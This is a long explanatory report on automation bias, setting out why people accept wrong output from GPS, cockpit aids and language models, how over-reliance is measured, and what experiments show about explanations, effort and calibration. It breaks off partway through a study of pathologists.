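# Treating computers as always correct: why people defer to machine output, and how dialogue between a person and a system can improve decisions

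## What it means to treat a computer as always correct

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output while discounting evidence against it or not looking for any. Psychologists who studied aircraft cockpits named it in the 1990s, and it has since become a concern in medicine, process control and military command. In this report, "system" means any machine whose output a person may act on, from a simple cockpit alarm to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots.

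The most familiar cases involve drivers. One from Colorado was reported in February by outlets including KOSI 101, in *Colorado Uber driver gets stuck after GPS tells him to take snowmobile* (2026). An Uber driver was taking four passengers to the town of Bailey, and his GPS route led over Georgia Pass, on a road reserved for snowmobiles. Nolan Deck of the outdoor site Unofficial Networks reported the rest, based on information from the sheriff's office. The passengers objected more than once that the route looked wrong, but the driver insisted on following the GPS. He drove past three large signs marking the road closed to wheeled vehicles, slid off the groomed snow and ended up in a ditch. A deputy pulled them out with a rope, unhurt, and the driver got a citation.

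The driver made a commission error, meaning he did the wrong thing because he followed a system's output. An omission error is a failure to act because the system raised no alarm. Someone makes an omission error if their car has been pulling to one side for miles and they keep driving because the tyre-pressure light is off.

In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the cockpit research, the psychologist Linda Skitka counts two kinds of conduct as commission errors. A person may follow a directive despite contrary indications, as the Uber driver did, or without checking it against other available information. CNN's *Amazon delivery van gets stuck after following GPS onto ‘dangerous’ mudflats* describes what may be an example of the second kind. A delivery driver bound for Foulness Island, on the Essex coast, followed a GPS route onto the Broomway, a six-mile footpath across tidal mudflats.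 The proper way onto the island goes through a barrier by a security office. The coastguard's account doesn't mention anyone warning him, so his mistake, if it was a commission error, was not checking the route.

Stories like these cannot show that the system caused the error, because people also ignore road signs when no computer is guiding them. Cowboy State Daily's *More Than 30 Travelers Tried To Bypass Closed I-80 On Wyoming Backroads* (2026) describes drivers who tried to avoid a closed interstate by taking two county roads, past signs warning that the roads were impassable in winter. None of them got through, and the article does not attribute their decision to their phones. Distinguishing automation bias from stubbornness requires a comparison with people who have no system to follow, which experimenters were already making in the 1990s.

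### Complacency, and trust that is justified

Complacency means looking less often at what the system is doing and at the raw information behind it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately, and the review proposed a single model for both. The two overlap, because a person who has stopped looking will miss whatever the system misses. But the Uber driver was already getting the information he needed from four people in the car.

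Following a system is usually sensible. A navigation app holds far more road data than any driver, and a driver who overruled it at every junction would be late most days. Skitka's first experiment measured how an automated aid affected people's performance. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched a map and a set of gauges for events, 100 in all, and had to press the correct button for each. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, and the other half had only the instruments. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and for six more its recommendation contradicted the instruments. The experimenters had told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that the instruments were always accurate.

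With the aid, students got 88.67 of the 100 events right on average; without it, 83.68. A student who had refused the aid on principle would probably have done worse. Yet the aided students missed 2.44 of the six unprompted events, against 0.18 in the other group, and they followed 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Breaking the totals down, the aid was worth about eleven extra correct responses on the 88 events where it worked, and it cost about six on the twelve where it failed. (The cost may look larger than it was. The study counted any reaction to an unprompted event, right or wrong, as a catch, and a student without an aid had no wrong recommendation to obey.)

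The aid was therefore worth having, and the students could have avoided much of what they lost by using it, because the instruments showed the right answer every time. It is reasonable to trust a system that is usually better than oneself. The fault in automation bias is failing to respond to evidence about the particular case.

A system that is usually right can still probably be wrong in a particular case when other evidence contradicts it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99 per cent of the routes an app recommends are passable, and that "road closed" signs stand on 90 per cent of the impassable routes and 0.1 per cent of the passable ones. Out of 100,000 routes, 99,000 are passable and 99 of those have a sign, while 1,000 are impassable and 900 of those have one. A driver who sees a sign is therefore on one of 999 routes, of which only 99 are passable. The chance of getting through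 has fallen from 99 per cent to about 10 per cent, although the app's overall accuracy hasn't changed.

It is harder to judge whether a person should have looked for evidence, because looking takes time and attention. Suppose a fraction *p* of a system's outputs is wrong, a check takes effort *c* and always finds the error, and acting on a wrong output causes a loss *L*. Checking is then worthwhile only when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. For an aid that is wrong 6 per cent of the time, the loss has to be more than about 17 times the effort of checking. A student with a joystick in one hand might reasonably decide that a glance at the gauge was not worth it, but a pilot about to shut down an engine could hardly justify skipping the check. Leaving some outputs unchecked is therefore sensible, and some errors that experimenters score as automation bias may not deserve the name. This reasoning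 does not excuse ignoring evidence already in view, because no further looking is needed.

Afterwards, the students estimated the aid's reliability at roughly 81 per cent, when the true figure was 94. Only three of the forty described it as completely reliable, and even those three gave it a failure rate above zero in other answers. Hardly anyone believed that the computer was always correct, yet the students acted as if it were in about two out of three of the cases where it was plainly wrong. Their behaviour is therefore hard to explain by an inflated belief in machines.

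### Over-reliance, under-reliance and calibration

People sometimes rely on computers too much and sometimes too little. Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, as when a clerk pays an invoice twice because the accounting program still lists it as unpaid. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right, as when a driver whose app once led him down a farm track ignores its correct warning of a traffic jam and gets stuck for an hour.

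These two terms describe only the result, not how the person reached it, so neither means the same as automation bias. A doctor may accept a wrong laboratory value when nothing in the patient's condition or file contradicts it and no further test is available. She has over-relied on the value, but she hasn't discounted contrary evidence or failed to look for any she could have found.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. If a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about eighty of them. The same test applies to a person's confidence and to a figure on a screen. Good calibration helps people decide what to check, since an output marked 60 per cent needs closer checking than one marked 99. However, calibration describes a set of cases, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast does not identify which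 days will be dry, and someone still has to check the weather to find out.

### Where the idea came from

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, raised this worry in *Ironies of Automation* before it had a name. She examined what remains for the human operator once engineers have automated everything they can, writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but then leave them an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate.

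Much of the work that automation leaves to people is monitoring, which they do badly. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. She also had little faith in the classic remedy of making operators keep a log, because people can copy figures down without taking them in.

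Bainbridge's more serious point was that a plant installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. The computer applies its rules faster, and to more variables, than anyone can follow in real time, so the operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. If the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, they have little reason to rely on that judgement to check it. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". The skills an operator would need to take over also decay without use, which led her to suggest that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

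She also knew of operators who resisted automation. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.

This explains why people monitoring a system miss things, but it explains less well why someone with accurate instruments would act on a recommendation that they contradict. Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center and later at San Francisco State University, studied this problem and called it automation bias. Aviation was the obvious place to study it, because the industry and its regulators had been automating cockpits to reduce human error, and Skitka's report warned that the aids might also create new kinds of error. She and her colleagues tested whether a second crew member helped. They also asked whether people who make commission errors never look at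 the other information, or see it and give it less weight because it does not come from the computer.

The remedy depends on whether a person never looks at the evidence or looks and then discounts it. A prompt to look may be enough in the first case, but in the second the person needs some reason to weigh the evidence differently.

### One-shot advice and dialogue

The navigation route and the cockpit recommendation are both one-shot advice, meaning the system gives its output once and the person accepts or rejects it. In a dialogue, each side can respond to the other and revise its answer.

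On Georgia Pass, the driver had a route and three signs that contradicted it, and he had to reconcile them on his own. In a dialogue, he could have told the system what the signs said. The system might then have withdrawn the route or shown the basis for it, perhaps a map with no seasonal closures, and he could have revised his own view in turn. Recalculating the route after a missed turn is a much more limited form of this, because the system takes into account where the car is but not why the driver turned off.

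Bainbridge had already made part of the case for dialogue. She argued that if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a pace the operators can follow, even when this is not the most technically efficient way. Otherwise an operator who disagrees cannot trace back through the steps to see how far he does agree. She also had reservations about computers simply giving advice, because operators who follow it react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves, and they get no practice in thinking.

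Discussion does not guarantee a better decision, however. Four passengers argued with the Uber driver, but he did not change what he was doing. During the Wyoming closures, Cowboy State Daily reported, guests at a lodge in Encampment showed Joan Javernick a Google Maps detour that led into the mountains, near a stretch of highway that closes for the winter. She told them they might become the newest Donner Party, after the pioneers who starved in the snow of the Sierra Nevada in the 1840s, and they stayed another night. Javernick had also been sceptical when locals first told her not to trust the app. Two anecdotes are not enough to show why one conversation worked and the other failed, and in both cases people were discussing a machine's output with each other. A machine that takes part in the conversation can supply evidence the person lacks, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

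That leaves two questions. Why do people defer to a system when they have, or could easily get, evidence that it is wrong? And does dialogue correct this, so that the person and system together make better decisions than either would alone?

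## Why people accept machine output without checking it

A person may accept a wrong output because they were too busy to look at it, decided that checking was not worth the trouble, or looked at it and found it convincing. Experimenters can partly separate these causes by changing one thing at a time, such as task difficulty, the payment for a right answer or the wording of the system's reply.

### Attention and effort

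In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both automation bias and complacency to limits on attention. Checking is easy to skip because skipping it has no visible consequence until the output is wrong. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), their analysis showed that people skip checks most when under heavy mental load.

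Load can come from a single task. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera which found that automation bias also affects people who are doing only one thing. People were more likely to trust a system unduly when it was harder to verify that it was working properly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on computer-aided pathology, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed and suggests that its effect depends on the task.

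People also accept wrong outputs when they have plenty of time and nothing else to attend to. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people weigh the effort of checking an output against the benefit. To test this, the researchers asked people which of four exits a maze led to and gave them a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. All 340 participants in the first experiment saw the suggested exit, and half also saw the suggested path highlighted on the maze.

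Participants who saw only the suggestion accepted wrong exits more often on mazes of 25 by 25 squares than on 10 by 10 mazes. Highlighting the path made no clear difference at either size, although the researchers had expected it to help on the larger one. On 50 by 50 mazes it did reduce over-reliance, because following a coloured line to see whether it crosses a wall is much easier than solving a maze that big. On a small maze the line saves almost no effort, because anyone can solve the maze at a glance. When the researchers wrote the path in words instead ("left, up, right"), people over-relied about as much as those who had no explanation.

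In another of the experiments, each of 114 people solved some mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher, although the AI performed equally well in both halves. At least some over-reliance must therefore come from people deciding how hard to try, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that deference to machines is a fixed feature of the mind.

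Published experiments as a group also fit this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts doing tasks that matched their own work. Five of the nine hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to make judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they had little reason to check anything. The comparison is loose, however, because experts also know more than casual workers, which makes their checks easier and more likely to succeed.

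### When a check is worth making

The earlier rule weighed the chance of an error, *p*, times the loss it would cause, *L*, against the cost of checking, *c*, and assumed that a check always finds the error. Real checks miss some, so the rule needs a fourth term, *d*, the chance that a check finds an error that is there. A check is then worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an accounting program gets 2 per cent of invoices wrong, a clerk's check catches half of the errors, and each missed error costs the firm £1,000. Checking an invoice then saves the firm an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × £1,000 = £10. If the clerk's time costs £20 an hour, the check is worth making as long as it takes less than half an hour.

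The experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues changed the values of the terms in this formula, though the researchers did not use it themselves. A bigger maze raised *c*, the highlighted path lowered it, and the larger bonus raised *L*. People responded in the direction the rule predicts in every case except the medium-sized maze.

People easily forget about *d*, the chance that a check will reveal a mistake. A clerk can quickly compare an invoice total with the program's own summary page, but if the program misread the invoice, the two figures will agree and the check will find nothing. Opening the original invoice takes longer but is much more likely to reveal the mistake. People who say they "always check" may be doing the first kind of check, which has almost no value however quick it is.

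The rule also leaves out the harm done when a checker wrongly rejects a correct output. If the clerk rejects 1 per cent of correct invoices, and each rejection costs £500 in late fees and lost supplier goodwill, the expected cost is 0.98 × 0.01 × £500 = £4.90 per invoice. That offsets about half of the £10. When the system is very reliable and the checker is rather unreliable, it may be best to accept most outputs without checking them.

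But people rarely know *p* and have to guess it. A person who guesses too low will skip checks worth making, even if the rest of their reasoning is sound.

### Guessing how often the system is wrong

Some of that guess comes from general beliefs about machines. Mary Dzindolet, a psychologist who studied military decision aids, used the term "perfect automation schema" for the expectation that a machine will make almost no errors. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies how people judge online media, described a related "machine heuristic", the mental shortcut of assuming a machine's output is more objective and accurate than a person's.

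Such beliefs probably matter, but people can over-rely without them, as Skitka's students did. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep the schema out of their maze experiments by calling the AI's outputs "suggestions" and stressing that participants could reject them, and they still found over-reliance. How the machine compares with oneself may count for more. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites 1992 work by Lee and Moray on the trade-off between trust in automation and self-confidence, in which people tended to follow a system when they trusted it more than their own judgement. Someone who thinks a program is right 80 per cent of the time has good reason to follow it if they expect to be right only 60 per cent of the time themselves, but accepting its answer unchecked is a mistake when an easy check would be more accurate than either.

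People also base this guess on experience. Romeo and Conti describe reliability as the strongest influence on trust. They note that a more accurate system can produce more automation bias, because people stop checking the output of a system that seems dependable.

A run of correct outputs is weaker evidence of a system's reliability than it feels. If a system's error rate *p* is constant and its errors are independent of each other, the chance of 50 correct outputs in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 5.8 per cent, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence, 50 correct outputs rule out only error rates above about 6 per cent. It takes about 300 in a row to rule out rates above 1 per cent.

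The best single guess is lower than the upper limit. If a person began with no idea of the error rate and considered every value from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, they should now put the chance of an error in the next output at 1 in 52, or just under 2 per cent. That is close to the figure in the invoice example, so after 50 perfect invoices the clerk should still be willing to spend nearly £10 on checking the next one. If the true rate is near the upper limit, the check is worth about £29. A clerk who concludes from the same record that the program doesn't make mistakes won't spend anything on checking.

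Even this assumes that someone would have noticed the errors. If the clerk's checks catch only half of them, 50 invoices that passed are compatible with an error rate of nearly 12 per cent. If nobody checked, the run shows only that nobody has complained yet. The record may also consist mostly of routine cases, which are weak evidence of how the system handles the occasional invoice in a foreign currency.

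In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured how an AI tool's record of errors affects people's willingness to use it. They showed 577 people ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

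People learned from the failures, but not much. A bidder who did not mind risk and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate would have bid 45 cents after one failure in ten attempts and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids dropped by 6 cents. Some of this difference is reasonable, since ten attempts are a small sample and participants wrote the tool's instructions themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's. The researchers also expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complicated ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complicated ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

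### Fluent answers and explanations

A person deciding whether to trust a cockpit alarm has little to go on besides its record. A language model also gives well-written reasons, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that this makes its advice more credible than that of older systems. The paper also points out that the model writes in the same voice on every topic. Human advisers often hesitate or change the subject when they stray outside their field, which can warn listeners, but a language model may give no such warning.

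Confident wording itself appears to affect how much people trust machine output. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which first-person hedges, like "I'm not sure, but", made people trust an AI less and answer more accurately.

Designers had hoped that explanations would help people reject bad advice by exposing the poor reasoning behind it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were favourable, or answered questions from an American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Those who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, they got 89 per cent right without an explanation and 88 per cent with an explanation of the AI's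 preferred answer. These explanations helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, so the overall score hardly changed.

The law questions show why this can happen. No program available to the researchers could write reasonable explanations for the answers, so one of the team wrote them. For the right answers, the researcher condensed a textbook's explanations. The textbook had none for the wrong answers, so the researcher made up a logical-sounding argument for each, in the same tone and at the same length. Readers therefore saw a decent argument whichever answer the AI recommended.

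A convincing explanation should make a reader more confident in an answer only if right answers come with convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. Kim and colleagues (2025) came close to measuring this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults factual questions together with answers written by ChatGPT, some of them wrong. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the justification at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. As these readers judged them, the explanations gave essentially no indication of which answers to believe.

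The explanations still raised acceptance. Participants agreed with 78.2 per cent of wrong answers when there was no explanation and 82.8 per cent when there was one. For right answers, the figures were 67.2 and 78.2 per cent. Agreement was higher for wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Agreement with wrong answers therefore partly reflects people's own misconceptions, and the effect of an explanation is the difference between the figures with and without one. Explanations also made people less curious. When a wrong answer had no explanation, 65.3 per cent of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 27.6 per cent when it had one. This is a problem for dialogue as a remedy, because a person who is satisfied with a wrong answer has no reason to continue the exchange.

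Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and participants did better on those. In one, the system claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the population of Brazil as 213 million and that of the continent as 430 million. Links to sources also helped. With links and no explanation, agreement with wrong answers fell to 68.2 per cent, although people opened a link in only about 28 per cent of cases. Adding an explanation to the links raised agreement to 76.9 per cent, close to the level with neither links nor an explanation.

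*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people respond to AI errors, draws a distinction from these results between features that make an answer easier to verify and features that make it look more authoritative or complete. This distinction reconciles Bansal and colleagues with Vasconcelos and colleagues. The highlighted path in the maze experiments made checking easy because the path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In a small follow-up with 15 people, the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed the wall, and the average rate of over-reliance fell to zero. An argument about a law question has no such visible sign of error, so checking it requires thinking through the question, which is the work the person was hoping to avoid.

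Irons and colleagues asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. Of these answers, 70 per cent were correct. One group had the full article, one had the three most relevant paragraphs, and one had a language model's explanation of the answer. The group with the explanation was the fastest, taking 25 seconds per answer on average, against 46 with the article and 33 with the paragraphs. It also accepted 86.5 per cent of the answers, against 71.5 per cent with the article and 64.7 per cent with the paragraphs.

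Those acceptance rates can be combined with each group's overall accuracy to work out roughly what happened to the right and wrong answers separately.

| Help given | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | about 26% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | about 19% | about 16% |
| Model's explanation | about 60% | about 2% |

The paragraphs helped people reject wrong answers but also led them to reject more right ones, perhaps because the relevant detail was sometimes missing. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because most answers were right and the people who accepted nearly everything got those right. Those people would have done much worse with a less accurate system. The gap in acceptance was larger for lists and summaries than for single facts, which is consistent with people relying more on an explanation when an answer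 is harder to check.

Irons and colleagues told the third group that "a different AI" would check each answer and say whether it was correct, but they had prompted the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. Participants therefore had some reason to treat the explanation as an independent second opinion, so their deference was less careless than it looks. They also trusted the AI that had extracted the answers more than the other groups did (5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 and 4.3), although the answers were of the same quality. The researchers suggest that people who had accepted more answers may have inferred that the AI was more accurate. If so, accepting answers without checking them can make an AI seem more accurate, which gives people a reason to accept more.

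An explanation could also give the case against an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. People accepted 54.2 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 58.0 per cent when they also saw an argument for it, and 46.9 per cent when they saw arguments for and against it. They accepted 60.4 per cent of the right answers when they saw only the answer, and 67.7 per cent when they saw arguments on both sides.

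That result is promising but shaky. With 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so chance alone would often produce a difference of about seven points. According to the paper's abstract, showing people the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates while working towards an answer, also makes them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but the paper's figures show no increase for wrong ones. People accepted 54.0 per cent of wrong answers both with and without the trace. They accepted 75.0 per cent of right answers with it, so the trace seems to have helped them. People's ratings of helpfulness were a poor guide to whether an explanation helped, since they called the trace helpful in only 56.5 per cent of cases, against 83.0 per cent for the one-sided argument, which had the worst record with wrong answers.

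### Who bears the loss

A person may also check less because they feel that the system, or whoever bought it, shares responsibility for the decision. People in groups often put in less effort when nobody can tell who did what, and the same could happen when the partner is a machine. There is less direct evidence for this than for effort or explanations, but the checking rule shows how it could work. For an employee, *L* is only the part of the loss that they bear. If the clerk expects to bear a tenth of a £1,000 loss because the manager chose the software, a check worth £10 to the firm is worth only £1 to the clerk. At £20 an hour, £1 pays for three minutes of the clerk's time, so the clerk will skip a five-minute check that the firm would want.

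The bonus in the maze experiment changed people's personal stake in much the same way, though the experiment did not test whether they felt responsible. Responsibility could also have the opposite effect. If a decision turns out badly, a doctor who took a colleague's advice can share the blame, but one who followed a program may expect to be blamed alone. That expectation could lead the doctor to check the program's advice more carefully or ignore it. The effect probably depends on whom the employer and the courts would hold responsible.

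### People who reject the machine

People often reject good advice from computers, so they do not simply defer to them. Dietvorst and colleagues named this algorithm aversion in 2015. Anthis and colleagues summarise it as people abandoning simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and judging the tool more harshly than they would a human adviser. Logg, Minson and Moore reported the reverse in 2019, finding that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement, and called this algorithm appreciation.

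The perfect automation schema could partly explain both. Someone who expects a machine to be nearly perfect will follow it readily at first, then take a single error as a sign that it is broken, whereas people expect a human adviser to make occasional mistakes. Romeo and Conti note that the first failure is especially damaging to trust. In the diagram experiment, the loss of trust was less dramatic, and people kept bidding for a tool that had failed half the time. But the experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it could not show whether people judged the machine more harshly than they would a person.

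In 2025, Jackson Lu, Xin Qin and colleagues made a larger attempt to reconcile the two findings. Their meta-analysis pooled the results of 163 earlier studies with more than 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan (2025), where Lu teaches, the team found that people tend to prefer an AI when they think it is more capable than a person at the task and see no need for the decision to take account of them as individuals. If either condition fails, they tend to prefer the human. This would explain why someone might accept a stock forecast from a program but want a human doctor to look at a mole, even if the program is better at recognising skin cancer.

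The team also found that people were more favourable to AI in studies that recorded their attitudes than in studies that recorded their behaviour. Surveys of public trust in AI are therefore an uncertain guide to what people will do with its output.

Most of this research concerns whether people would rather consult a person or a computer. Automation bias concerns what they do with a particular output once they have it. People who prefer to consult a person can easily end up relying on unchecked machine output. A patient may insist on seeing a dermatologist because she doesn't want a computer to diagnose her, and the dermatologist may then accept a wrong reading from the clinic's software because checking it would take another ten minutes.

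## How often people follow wrong output, and how it is measured

If a dermatologist approves a wrong diagnosis from the clinic's software, she may have deferred to it or made the same mistake on her own. Her final diagnosis is the same in both cases, so an experimenter has to know what she would have said without the software. The simplest way to find out is to ask for her diagnosis before showing her the software's.

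### Answering twice

In the standard experiment, a person answers a question, sees the system's answer and then answers again. Psychologists call this the judge-adviser design, because the system advises and the person makes the final decision. Sniezek and Buckley described it in 1995 for advice between people, and most researchers who study advice from machines now use it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people can tell good AI advice from bad. In 20 of them, participants answered before they saw the advice.

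*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a person's first answer already agreed with the system, the second answer doesn't show whether they relied on the system or simply thought the same thing. The useful cases are those in which only the first answer or only the system's advice was right. Someone who was right and then sees wrong advice can keep their answer or abandon it, while someone who was wrong and then sees right advice can correct the mistake or stick to it.

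Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people each answer 20 yes-or-no questions with help from a system that is right 80 per cent of the time. They give 200 pairs of answers:

| First answer | System's answer | Final answer | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right (kept) | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (abandoned) | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (corrected) | 22 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (kept) | 18 |
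| Right | Right | Right | 120 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 15 |

In 25 cases, people had the right answer and then received wrong advice. They gave up their answer in ten of these, so the over-reliance rate is 10 ÷ 25, or 40 per cent. In another 40 cases, people had a wrong answer and then received right advice. They ignored the advice in 18 of these, so the under-reliance rate is 18 ÷ 40, or 45 per cent.

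A system can help people overall even when rates like these look alarming. The ten people were right 145 times before the advice and 157 times after it, because they corrected 22 mistakes and changed only ten right answers to wrong ones.

The design has two weaknesses. First, a person who guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so some of the ten "abandoned" answers may have been lucky guesses that people had no reason to defend. Second, participants gave an answer before seeing the system's output, but outside the laboratory the output is usually on the screen from the start. People who have already committed to an answer may be more reluctant to drop it. If so, the experiments understate how often people follow wrong output in ordinary use.

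### One set of answers, four rates

A researcher could honestly report several figures besides 40 per cent from the table in the example. The system gave wrong advice 40 times, and people abandoned a right answer in ten of those cases, or 25 per cent. They ended up with the system's wrong answer in 25 of the 40 cases, or about 63 per cent, counting those in which they had been wrong from the start. The ten abandoned answers are 5 per cent of all 200.

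Studies differ in which cases they include in the denominator. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses the narrowest denominator, counting only cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) includes all trials with wrong advice. Participants overrode the AI in 40.0 per cent of those trials when it gave no explanation and in 37.7 per cent when it gave one, a difference that could be due to chance.

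According to Raees and Papangelis, ten of their 22 studies judged people by their final answers alone, and another ten also considered their first answers. The remaining two used a scheme in which switching from a wrong answer to the system's right one is classed as "beneficial over-reliance". In most other papers, this would not count as over-reliance.

The lowest figure, 5 per cent, depends on the system as well as the people. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *k* is the chance that a person would have got those cases right alone, and *o* is the over-reliance rate in the narrow sense, then the share of all answers that the system spoils is

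*p* × *k* × *o*

In the example this is 0.20 × 0.625 × 0.40 = 0.05, or 5 per cent. If the same people used a system that was wrong half as often, the result would fall to 2.5 per cent even though they were no more careful.

In the simulated flights described earlier (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999), the error rate depends heavily on which events are counted. The students followed 65 per cent of the six wrong recommendations and missed 41 per cent of the six events for which the aid gave no prompt. These errors amount to about 53 per cent of the twelve events on which the aid failed, but only 6.4 per cent of all 100 events.

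The students did not answer each question twice, but the group without an aid missed only 3 per cent of the same unprompted events. The aid therefore accounts for nearly all of the 41 per cent miss rate.

### Errors that the experimenters planted

Radiologists have done little better than students in some experiments. In a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists graded how suspicious breast images looked, using the standard scale. Each image came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI. After ten practice images with correct suggestions, the radiologists read 40 more, 12 of them with deliberately wrong suggestions. The figures below show the percentage of images they graded correctly, separately for the 28 with correct suggestions and the 12 with wrong ones.

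| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table does not give an over-reliance rate in the narrow sense, because the radiologists never graded the images without a suggestion. They rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they would presumably have got some of the other 12 images wrong unaided. Those 12 may also have been harder than the rest, but that is very unlikely to account for the whole of the least experienced group's fall from 80 per cent to 20.

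Experience clearly helped, though the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of those images wrong. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found that experience gave more complete protection. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 both with and without the AI. With so few readers, one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could have a large effect on that last result.

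Wrong advice from a language model can also mislead doctors, even those trained in its faults. In a randomised trial from 2025, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. One group saw the model's suggestions unchanged, and the other saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent on average for diagnostic reasoning, and the second scored 73.3 per cent.

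That difference of about 12 points is an average over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the difference was about 23 points on each case with wrong advice. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether the physicians with the flawed suggestions did worse than they would have done alone. Some of the difference between the groups is to be expected, because anyone who uses advice will tend to do worse when the advice is worse.

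*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, includes both the mammography experiment and the trial of trained physicians among its main evidence of harm. The review treats that evidence as a reason for further research, because it comes from single studies or from designs that leave other explanations open. That caution seems right for the size of the effect, but its existence is harder to doubt, since groups as different as students using joysticks and practising radiologists have shown it.

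### Errors that a model really made

Planted errors may differ from those a working system makes. They may be too obvious, or they may occur in cases where a real system would never fail. *Stuck on Suggestions* avoided this problem by giving pathologists the output of a working image-recognition model, including its mistakes.

The 28 experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated what percentage of the cells in each tissue image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, judged them again with the model's estimate on the screen. The researchers called an estimate correct if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true value, because one kind of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells to work.

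The experts made 560 estimates with the model's help. In 67 cases, they moved their estimate across the 25 per cent line to the side the model's estimate was on. This was right 29 times and wrong 38 times. The paper reports its rate of automation bias as 7 per cent, which is 38 out of 560.

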